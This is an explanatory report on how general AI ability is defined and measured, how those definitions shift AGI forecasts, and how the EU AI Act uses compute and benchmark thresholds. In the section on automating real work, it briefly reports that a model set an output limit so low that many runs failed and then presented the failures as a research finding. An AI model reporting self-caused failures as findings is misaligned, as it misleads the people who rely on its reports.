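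The example also shows where substitution stops working. If Heron has only enough computing power for 20 experiments, it can expect 0.4 useful results. Even with 200 experiments, it needs judgment to recognise the four useful results. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise by playing millions of games, but an experiment on living cells can take weeks. The weakness in Go is another reason not to rely on substitutes, because an opponent who found it could beat a program that looked unbeatable.

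The proxy argument is convincing about thresholds, but it doesn't show that general ability is a poor predictor. Smoking predicts lung cancer well, even though people can get lung cancer without smoking. Similarly, a general score might be a good predictor of which AI systems can break into networks, even though they might not need to match people at everything to do so. Finding out requires comparing general scores with what systems do in practice.

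### A measure over all possible tasks

The most ambitious definition of general ability doesn't refer to people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The agent is π. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, which is at most 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes μ. The sum includes every such environment that a computer could simulate.

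Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has about a billionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. Almost everyone would consider 10 the more intelligent answer.

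Nobody can compute the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can find K for all of them. Confirming that a description is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition and leave practical tests to later work, such as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

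The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score by definition. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that if a different language sets the weights, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any strategy that a computer can follow can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The languages in the proof are contrived, but nobody has found a natural one that everyone should use.

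Even if we knew a system's score, we could predict little about how well it would do a particular job. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, has a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, although that program would play chess very badly. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost the whole score depends on environments that can be described in at most 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex.

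The network of one real hospital would certainly take more than 40 bits to describe, so if Heron lost all ability to break into it, its score would fall by less than a trillionth (2⁻⁴⁰). That loss of ability would still matter to the hospital. Genewein and colleagues, who use the measure as an informal basis for defining AGI and ASI, also accept that actual systems' abilities may be jagged compared with people's.

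### A common factor in test scores

Results from real tests give more support to the idea of general ability. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the analysis found a general factor, much as analyses of human test scores do.

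Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used a related method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A single component explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on standard benchmarks. They also used general ability, measured with simpler tests, to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, which is closer to practical work. The predictions were accurate.

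The common factor could come largely from the range of models in these studies, which runs from small, weak ones to the best of their time. Similarly, height, vocabulary and running speed rise together among children aged five to fifteen because all three increase with age, but height is a poor predictor of vocabulary among ten-year-olds.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each test score is the sum of a general part, which varies between models with standard deviation G, and a part specific to that test, with standard deviation S. The correlation between two tests is then

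r = G² / (G² + S²)

Suppose S is 3 points. Across all models, where G might be 10 points, the correlation is 100/109, or 0.92. Among the leading models, where G might be only 1 point, the correlation falls to 1/10, or 0.10. Even though the tests are the same, a general score that separates strong models from weak ones almost perfectly is nearly useless for choosing between the best two.

### Rating what each task demands

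A task can be hard because it takes a lot of reasoning or because it takes obscure knowledge, and a single general score does not separate the two. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate more than 16,000 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, following written descriptions of each level. The scales cover demands such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences.

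They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This is similar to METR's time horizon, but uses rated demand instead of human working time. They also trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. It predicted more accurately than programs that worked directly from the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of its training data.

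Microsoft, which took part in the work, reported about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would answer correctly. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. The better predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks are stronger evidence that the scales capture something general.

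This supports using general abilities to predict performance, but it takes 18 of them, which is closer to a cognitive profile than to a single level. The tasks were also questions with answers that someone could mark. A week of office work would be much harder to rate this way, because workers often discover what the job demands only while doing it.

### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does use a single number. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and can compare models that never took the same test. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, B's results link A to C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model, which resembles item response theory. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability:

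expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose Heron has a capability of 150. With an invented slope of 0.2, the formula predicts that it will score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 145 and 27% on one of difficulty 155. A fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the known results. The scale's units are arbitrary, and are set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and a version of GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

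The index can be converted back into scores on each benchmark. In data accompanying Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142 and scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems but only 19% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI fits its conversion curves to results it already has, so a close fit to those results doesn't show how well the index would predict scores on a new test. A fairer check is to leave out one benchmark, recalculate the index and see how well it predicts the scores on it.

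A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But on a version of the index for software engineering, Fable led by 167 to 164. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable's overall score at 166. This two-point rise, presumably due to new results, was as large as Astra's original lead.

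A single capability score is harder to defend when the scale includes people as well as AI models. The forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so no single difficulty rating fits both. The post replaces the single scale with four abilities. It also cites Epoch AI's analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which suggests that even AI models differ from one another in more than one way. A single index can therefore rank models fairly well without being a good measure of how close they are to human ability.

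### The test on real work

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho argued that complex benchmarks are a flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. He tried to automate some of his own tasks, and AI failed all of them.

By October his colleagues had expanded this into a set of 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on the criteria they would apply to an employee. They would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, although Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the criteria on average. While running a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable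 was given many examples of Epoch AI's charts but produced a cluttered one.

In that round, two models with similar index scores did equally well at the work. In the next round, in November, Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that two models that roughly tied on the index performed differently. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings, the skill Heron would need to find its four useful results among 200.

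The result that "none met the standard on any task" partly reflects which tasks were included. Hong, Burnham and Bye had removed a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If tasks are removed once AI can do them, AI will keep failing the tasks that remain in the test.

To be usable, work also has to meet every important requirement. Suppose a report has to satisfy ten criteria, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, about 1 report in 74 meets all ten. At 82%, about 1 in 7 does, and at 95%, about 6 in 10 do. Real criteria aren't independent, and some matter more than others, but this pattern helps explain why steady progress in general ability can produce almost no usable work for a long time and then a great deal of it.

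A reader's comment on the October article cites a similar contrast from the Remote Labor Index, a test based on 240 real freelance projects. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of them to an acceptable standard, despite scoring 57% on the ten-ability definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. The two percentages can both be correct because they measure different things, but the 57% should not be read as a forecast of how much work a model can do.

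Even these work tests are easier than most jobs. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two other tests of digital work. They expect progress on them to track real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

### How much one gap shows

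A gap of 17 points between two models with tied index scores is consistent with the claim that general ability predicts performance at work. Models with higher scores may generally do better work even if the index can't predict which of two tied models will do better. The gap does put a rough limit on how precise a prediction can be.

If the index predicts each model's work score with a typical error of s points, two models tied on the index would typically differ by about 1.4 × s in their work scores, so a 17-point gap suggests that s is around 12. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for s runs from about 5 points to an upper limit too high to be informative. Adding the October pair, which were nearly level on the index and had equal work scores, lowers the best estimate to about 8.5. The index therefore probably can't predict work scores to within a few points, but two pairs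 of models are too few to show whether it predicts them fairly well or poorly.

Chance could also account for part of the gap. There were 11 tasks in October. If the difference between the models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of, say, 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the true gap could easily be 5 points or 30.

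Which of the two models ranks higher also depends on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 areas, including finance, law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. It is better at some kinds of work than others, so its low score at Epoch AI doesn't mean that it is good at tests but bad at practical work in general. The previous Astra had already shown the same weakness on the software engineering index. Scores for a particular field may therefore predict practical ability where the overall score doesn't.

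It is harder to predict whether a system will cross a threshold than how well it will perform on average. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, a fifth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index ranked the two correctly, but nobody could have predicted from a four-point gap that Sol would fail every attempt at Zero Energy and Astra would succeed in every run that finished.

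### Where a general score is a fair guide

| Functional ability | Is a general score a fair guide? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering hard questions in science or mathematics | Yes, and a score for the field is better | The tests closely resemble the task |
| Short, well-defined coding or data analysis | Mostly | Someone can specify and check the result |
| Breaking into a protected network | For ranking models that are far apart, but not for locating a threshold | A small rise in the score can accompany a jump from no successes to all successes |
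| Open-ended research and design | Only roughly | Judgment matters, and tied models can differ widely |
| Helping a novice with laboratory work | Poor | The result also depends on the novice's hands and questions |
| Keeping power stations and chip factories running without people | No | The result depends on which machines exist and what they control |

The last two rows would stay the same even with a perfect measure of general ability, because the outcome depends on things outside the AI system. The other rows could change. The gap between test scores and performance on open-ended work may shrink if developers start training models on such work as heavily as they now train them on mathematics.

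Scores on general tests are a fair guide to what a system can do only if the system is general. A low score is not evidence that a specialized system is safe. A model trained only on biological data might be unable to answer a simple question in English, and would score close to zero on almost any general test, but it could still design a dangerous protein.

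## How does the choice of definition change forecasts?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on how the question defines it. Two definitions that seem to describe nearly the same event can produce dates decades apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence, though it is now old. It reports a survey from autumn 2023 answered by 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each researcher received randomly assigned questions, so different but similar groups answered the two questions below.

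| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | All occupations are "fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each one better and at lower cost than people |
| People answering | 1,714 | 774 |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |

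In both questions, Grace and colleagues told people to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Each person gave three pairs, each consisting of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The gap between the two dates has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys of the series. In 2016, the 352 researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) expected full automation to take 122 years.

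Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions got different answers, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, people had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" does. People may also have thought that occupations include physical work and tasks don't, or have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

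*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, makes that last mistake. It describes the full-automation estimate as requiring "economic deployment", which the question had ruled out. Language models drafted most of the report, but its human authors checked it. People filling in a long survey could easily have misread the question in the same way.

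The two questions differed in several ways, so the survey can't show which difference mattered. Another experiment in the survey kept the definition the same and varied the question format. Half the respondents gave the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The others gave its chance of arriving within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight. Using only one of them would have produced a date of about 2040 or 2057.

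The predicted dates have proved inaccurate. The same researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, about three years after the forecast.

### Current forecasts and their definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median forecaster in each group thought there was an 80% chance of that. If the medians describe one typical expert, that expert's overall chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and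 reaches 50% in about 2057.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, give much earlier dates on two long-running questions. One is about the first "weakly general" AI system, which must pass a Turing test, a test of ambiguous pronouns, a school-level maths exam and a test on a difficult video game. The other is about the first "general" system, which must pass a longer and harder Turing test, answer exam and programming questions, and have the robotic skill to assemble a model car.

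Other forecasters use functional milestones. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by a specific date.

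| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes four set tests | Median September 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median mid-2028 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
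| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | Median November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A system on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Medians 2047 and 2050, if before 2100 |

The institute's definition is demanding because it includes the word "every", so a system that outperformed top professionals in all but one office occupation would not qualify. This strictness probably explains part of the 17-to-20-year gap between the panel's dates and Metaculus's date for "general" AI. But different people made these forecasts, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

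The panel may simply underestimate the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

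People can also disagree widely when they answer the same question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The choice of milestone also mattered. Only 5% of US workers, and a little over half of the staff, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. In both groups, more people expected AI to achieve something hardly any human does than expected it to do most of an ordinary job. These answers can be consistent, because AI could make one such discovery without being reliable at the many different tasks in a job.

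Charts that pool forecasts can hide differences in definition. FutureSearch plots several well-known forecasters under one definition, the automation of most purely cognitive labour, and admits that applying it to some of them is "a bit of a stretch".

### Ten years or fifty for self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagree about when self-sufficient AI might arrive. Both use Cotra's definition, which is AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human died. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in *Planned Obsolescence* that such AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the two, Lee gave a median of 50 years. He put the chance that it happens within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never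 happens at 10% or 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their brains. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make those bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying.

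Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of situations about ten years ago, and the remaining errors took far longer to fix than people expected.

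Once a good humanoid robot exists, Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to have 100 million or a billion of them in use. Simple arithmetic supports this. If manufacturers build 10,000 robots this year and double production every year, they will have built about 20 million in ten years and will pass 100 million three years later. If they triple production every year, the ten-year total is nearly 900 million. Cotra's forecast therefore requires very fast growth, far fewer robots than Lee expects, or a different route, such as the one she suggests, in which superintelligent systems develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Most of Lee's 50 years is the wait for a good enough robot, and the length of that wait is much harder to estimate than the growth of production.

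Lee's second argument concerns tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those skills by then, because chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning by trial and error. Her reply is fairly convincing if people automate the factories gradually, with experienced workers there to correct the machines. It is weaker against Lee's doubt that replacing the workers would be hugely profitable, since he suspects that most routine work in chip factories is already automated.

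The supply chain is a bigger problem for Cotra. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. The remaining tasks are scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces, and few would be worth automating individually. Cotra responds that general-purpose robots will learn many such tasks at once, as language models learned coding, conversation and history together. But this assumes such robots will arrive soon, which Lee and Cotra disagree about.

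Lee's forecast also depends on the milestone. He thinks AI could run a society through people who wear cameras and follow instructions from earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people, but he doubts Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand of them would be enough. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls. Lee would watch the number, cost and durability of humanoid robots. Both would learn from these measurements long before anyone could tell whether AI was self-sufficient.

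### Questions that someone can settle

In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The report grades its predictions the following year, and a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. But Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that the report doesn't define AGI, so there are no conditions to check.

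A forecasting question is resolvable if people who disagree about AI would still agree on how it turned out. Such a question needs a named test, a judge, a deadline and a rule for unclear cases. Forecasters also have to know what conditions to assume. AI Futures Project acknowledged in mid-2026 that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. It now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible.

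A forecasting question can use a panel to judge whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's question resolves when more than half of its panellists agree that it does. This avoids having to build an enormous test, but people are then forecasting the panel's opinion, which could lag behind the technology. Such forecasts are also easy to misreport. The institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of an error over a question framed this way, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

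*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) comes closer to a named test. Its 2019 survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. It took the tasks from O*NET, a database of occupations. This definition specifies the task list, the share of tasks, the reference group and the year, but not who would run the comparison or how.

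The next table completes that question and turns self-sufficiency into something people could test. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Human comparison: will AI match office workers? | Functional: will AI keep itself running? |
|---|---|---|
| Test | One AI system on public sale beats the median of 30 paid workers on at least 90 of 100 non-physical tasks drawn at random from O*NET | Machines run a chip factory and its power station for 90 days at half the normal output or more |
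| Conditions | Workers use the tools of January 2026; the AI costs at most five times their pay | Nobody is on site or giving instructions; the factory may store parts and materials beforehand |
| Judge | A named testing institute, with graders who don't know which work is the AI's | A named engineering inspectorate, with access to cameras and logs |
| Deadline | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2035 |
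| Unclear cases | A tie counts for the workers; if nobody runs the test, the question is void | Any human intervention ends the attempt; if nobody tries, the answer is no |

The human-comparison question leaves out the parts of work that don't fit into a test. A system could write a better budget, job advertisement and customer apology than most managers but still be unable to run a department for a year. Luck also affects the result, because the tasks are sampled at random. If Heron, the imaginary system from earlier sections, beats the workers on 87% of all the tasks in the database, it still has nearly a one-in-four chance of passing with 90 or more out of 100. Forecasts also depend on the rule for what happens if no test is run. If institutes run the test only when a system looks likely to pass, forecasts will describe those favourable cases and not the world in general.

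The functional question leaves out most of what makes self-sufficiency important. It excludes the quartz mine and the companies that make the factory's machines, and it covers 90 days instead of an indefinite future. A factory that ran out of spare parts on day 91 would still pass. A "no" would also be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the machines weren't capable or that no owner was willing to risk an expensive factory on the trial. Forecasters would therefore have to predict factory owners' decisions as well as AI progress.

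Sarma and colleagues argue that precise criteria probably make forecasts earlier, because a narrow target is easier to reach than a broad idea of AGI. Metaculus's early dates fit this argument, but precise criteria don't always have this effect. The factory question could resolve later than the ability it is meant to detect, and a question that requires a single system to pass several unrelated tests may stay open because nobody has a reason to run them all.

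### When the milestone is close

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. This is partly because the same gap between an easier and a harder milestone is proportionally larger when the easier one is closer. A three-year gap adds 10% to a forecast of 30 years, but it doubles a forecast of three years and quadruples a forecast of one.

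Around the start of 2025, the median forecast was December 2026 on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and April 2030 on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The "general" system was therefore forecast to be about 2.7 times as far away as the "weakly general" one. By the second half of 2026, it was about four times as far away, because the first date was much closer but the gap between the dates had barely changed, at a little over three years.

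Cotra's own forecasts also fit her claim. She expects AI research to reach adequacy, the point where AI alone could make some progress, within a couple of years. She thinks parity, where losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, could take another couple of years, and supremacy, where people only get in the way, up to one more year. Her answer to "when will AI automate AI research?" could therefore be two, four or five years, depending on which milestone is meant.

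However, a definition can matter this much even when the milestone is distant. The 2023 survey put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away and full automation 93 years away, almost four times as far. Some changes of definition have only a small effect. A simple model from the AI Futures Project uses Kokotajlo's estimates that AI already doubles the speed of coding and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The model assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, so it takes about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. Requiring a 32-fold speed-up instead adds less than four months.

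A stricter numerical threshold changes a forecast little when the quantity it measures is growing fast. Adding a new kind of obstacle to the definition, such as physical work or the last few occupations, can change it much more. Forecasts also depend on which stage they refer to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability from its widespread use and its effects on society. A forecast of AGI by 2030 is therefore compatible with a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045.

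Forecasts also change a lot when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues put Metaculus's median for AGI at about 2033 in early 2026, and an earlier copy of the Metaculus list from that year gives June 2028 for "weakly general" AI. Both dates had moved later since the start of 2025, and both then moved earlier within months. Someone who compares a January forecast under one definition with a September forecast under another could easily mistake a change in forecasters' views for an effect of the definition's wording, or the reverse.

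A gap of a few years between forecasts can matter more for planning when the forecast dates are near. A government that needs three years to prepare for AGI would have enough time whether it was forecast for 2047 or 2050, but if the forecasts were one year and four years away, it would have enough time only under the second. Sarma and colleagues cite policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

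## Which kind of definition works in laws, contracts and treaties?

The organisers of a forecasting tournament can void a question that turns out to be badly worded. A regulator can't do that with a law, and the company on the other side of the dispute may have billions of dollars at stake. A legal trigger, the condition that makes a rule apply, therefore has to pass tests that a research definition can ignore:

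- A developer can tell in advance whether the rule will apply.
- Someone other than the interested party can decide whether a system meets the condition.
- Deciding costs little enough to do it for every system.
- A developer can't escape the rule with a cheap change that leaves the danger as it was.

Suppose a law required a licence for any AI system able to take over a hospital's network. This functional definition describes the harm well, but it is a poor trigger for a licence requirement. The developers of Heron, the imaginary system from earlier, couldn't know before training whether they would need a licence. A convincing test needs a realistic network, which can take months to build. The developers could also test Heron with a bad harness and truthfully report that it failed. Requiring a licence for "any system as intelligent as a human" would be worse, because the developers could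 also choose which humans to compare Heron with.

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this in two steps. Something easy to count, usually the computing power used in training, determines which developers a law covers. Definitions of capability then apply when those developers have to assess what their models can do.

### The EU's AI Act

The broadest relevant category in the EU's AI Act is the general-purpose AI model, which displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition doesn't compare the model with people or specify how many tasks make a wide range. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines to clarify the definition. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, images or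 video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the official text as of July 2026. The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models.

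That definition compares models with other models, so it is neither functional nor a comparison with people. The best model would have high-impact capabilities even if every leading model were harmless, while a model from the year before that could design a pandemic virus might not qualify if all the leading models could do so too. *Article 3* of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a model gets the "systemic risk" label for its capabilities, before anyone has assessed either.

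The Act presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so nobody has to measure them to apply the law. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception. A company that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations so inefficiently that its model performs like a much older one might have a good case. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

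The Commission can also designate a smaller model. *Annex XIII* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the kinds of input and output, and how many businesses use the model. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

This design is sensible because the number takes almost no effort to check and puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model, while the power to designate covers some of the models that the number misses. But the number dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. According to LexisNexis'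 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed reviewing the threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If 30 models a year crossed the threshold and a thorough evaluation of each took one person-year, the work would occupy 30 of the 36 staff.

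### Measuring "the most advanced" with tests

The Act also allows the Commission to identify high-impact capabilities directly, using benchmarks. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out how to do this in a study for the Commission's research centre. They rely on the common factor in models' test scores, and their example combines four public tests into one number:

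Score = 2.60 × K + 3.27 × S + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × P − 5.25

K is the fraction of questions a model gets right on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. S is the same fraction for GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), M for MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics) and P for HumanEval (short programming tasks). The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, as the reference. It scores 0.99.

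Suppose Heron gets 75% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 70% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval. Its combined score is about 2.05, far above the threshold. To avoid the heavier duties by lowering only the GPQA-diamond result, its developers would have to bring it down to about 27%, which would look suspicious because it is hardly better than guessing among four options. Lowering every result by about 10.5 points would also be enough, and the scores would be much easier to pass off as those of a mediocre model.

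To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest testing in stages and stopping early if a model does badly. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be excluded without further tests. This makes evasion easier, because Heron's developers would only have to lower its score on one test by a little over ten points.

The study proposes several defences. Developers couldn't train on the test questions to raise or lower a score, and if the regulator got a better result with the same method, the regulator's result would count. Low scores would also put off customers, though a developer could weaken this deterrent by publishing excellent results on other tests that buyers care about more.

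Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the tests, the threshold and the instructions every six months, and dropping any test on which the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum. They suspected that HumanEval had already reached that point in 2025. Raising the threshold would remove older models from the class even though they hadn't changed. This follows from the Act's wording, but it would be an odd way to treat a model whose abilities were still dangerous. Regular updates also make planning harder, because a company that starts training in January can't know what the threshold will be in July.

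### What a company writes to comply

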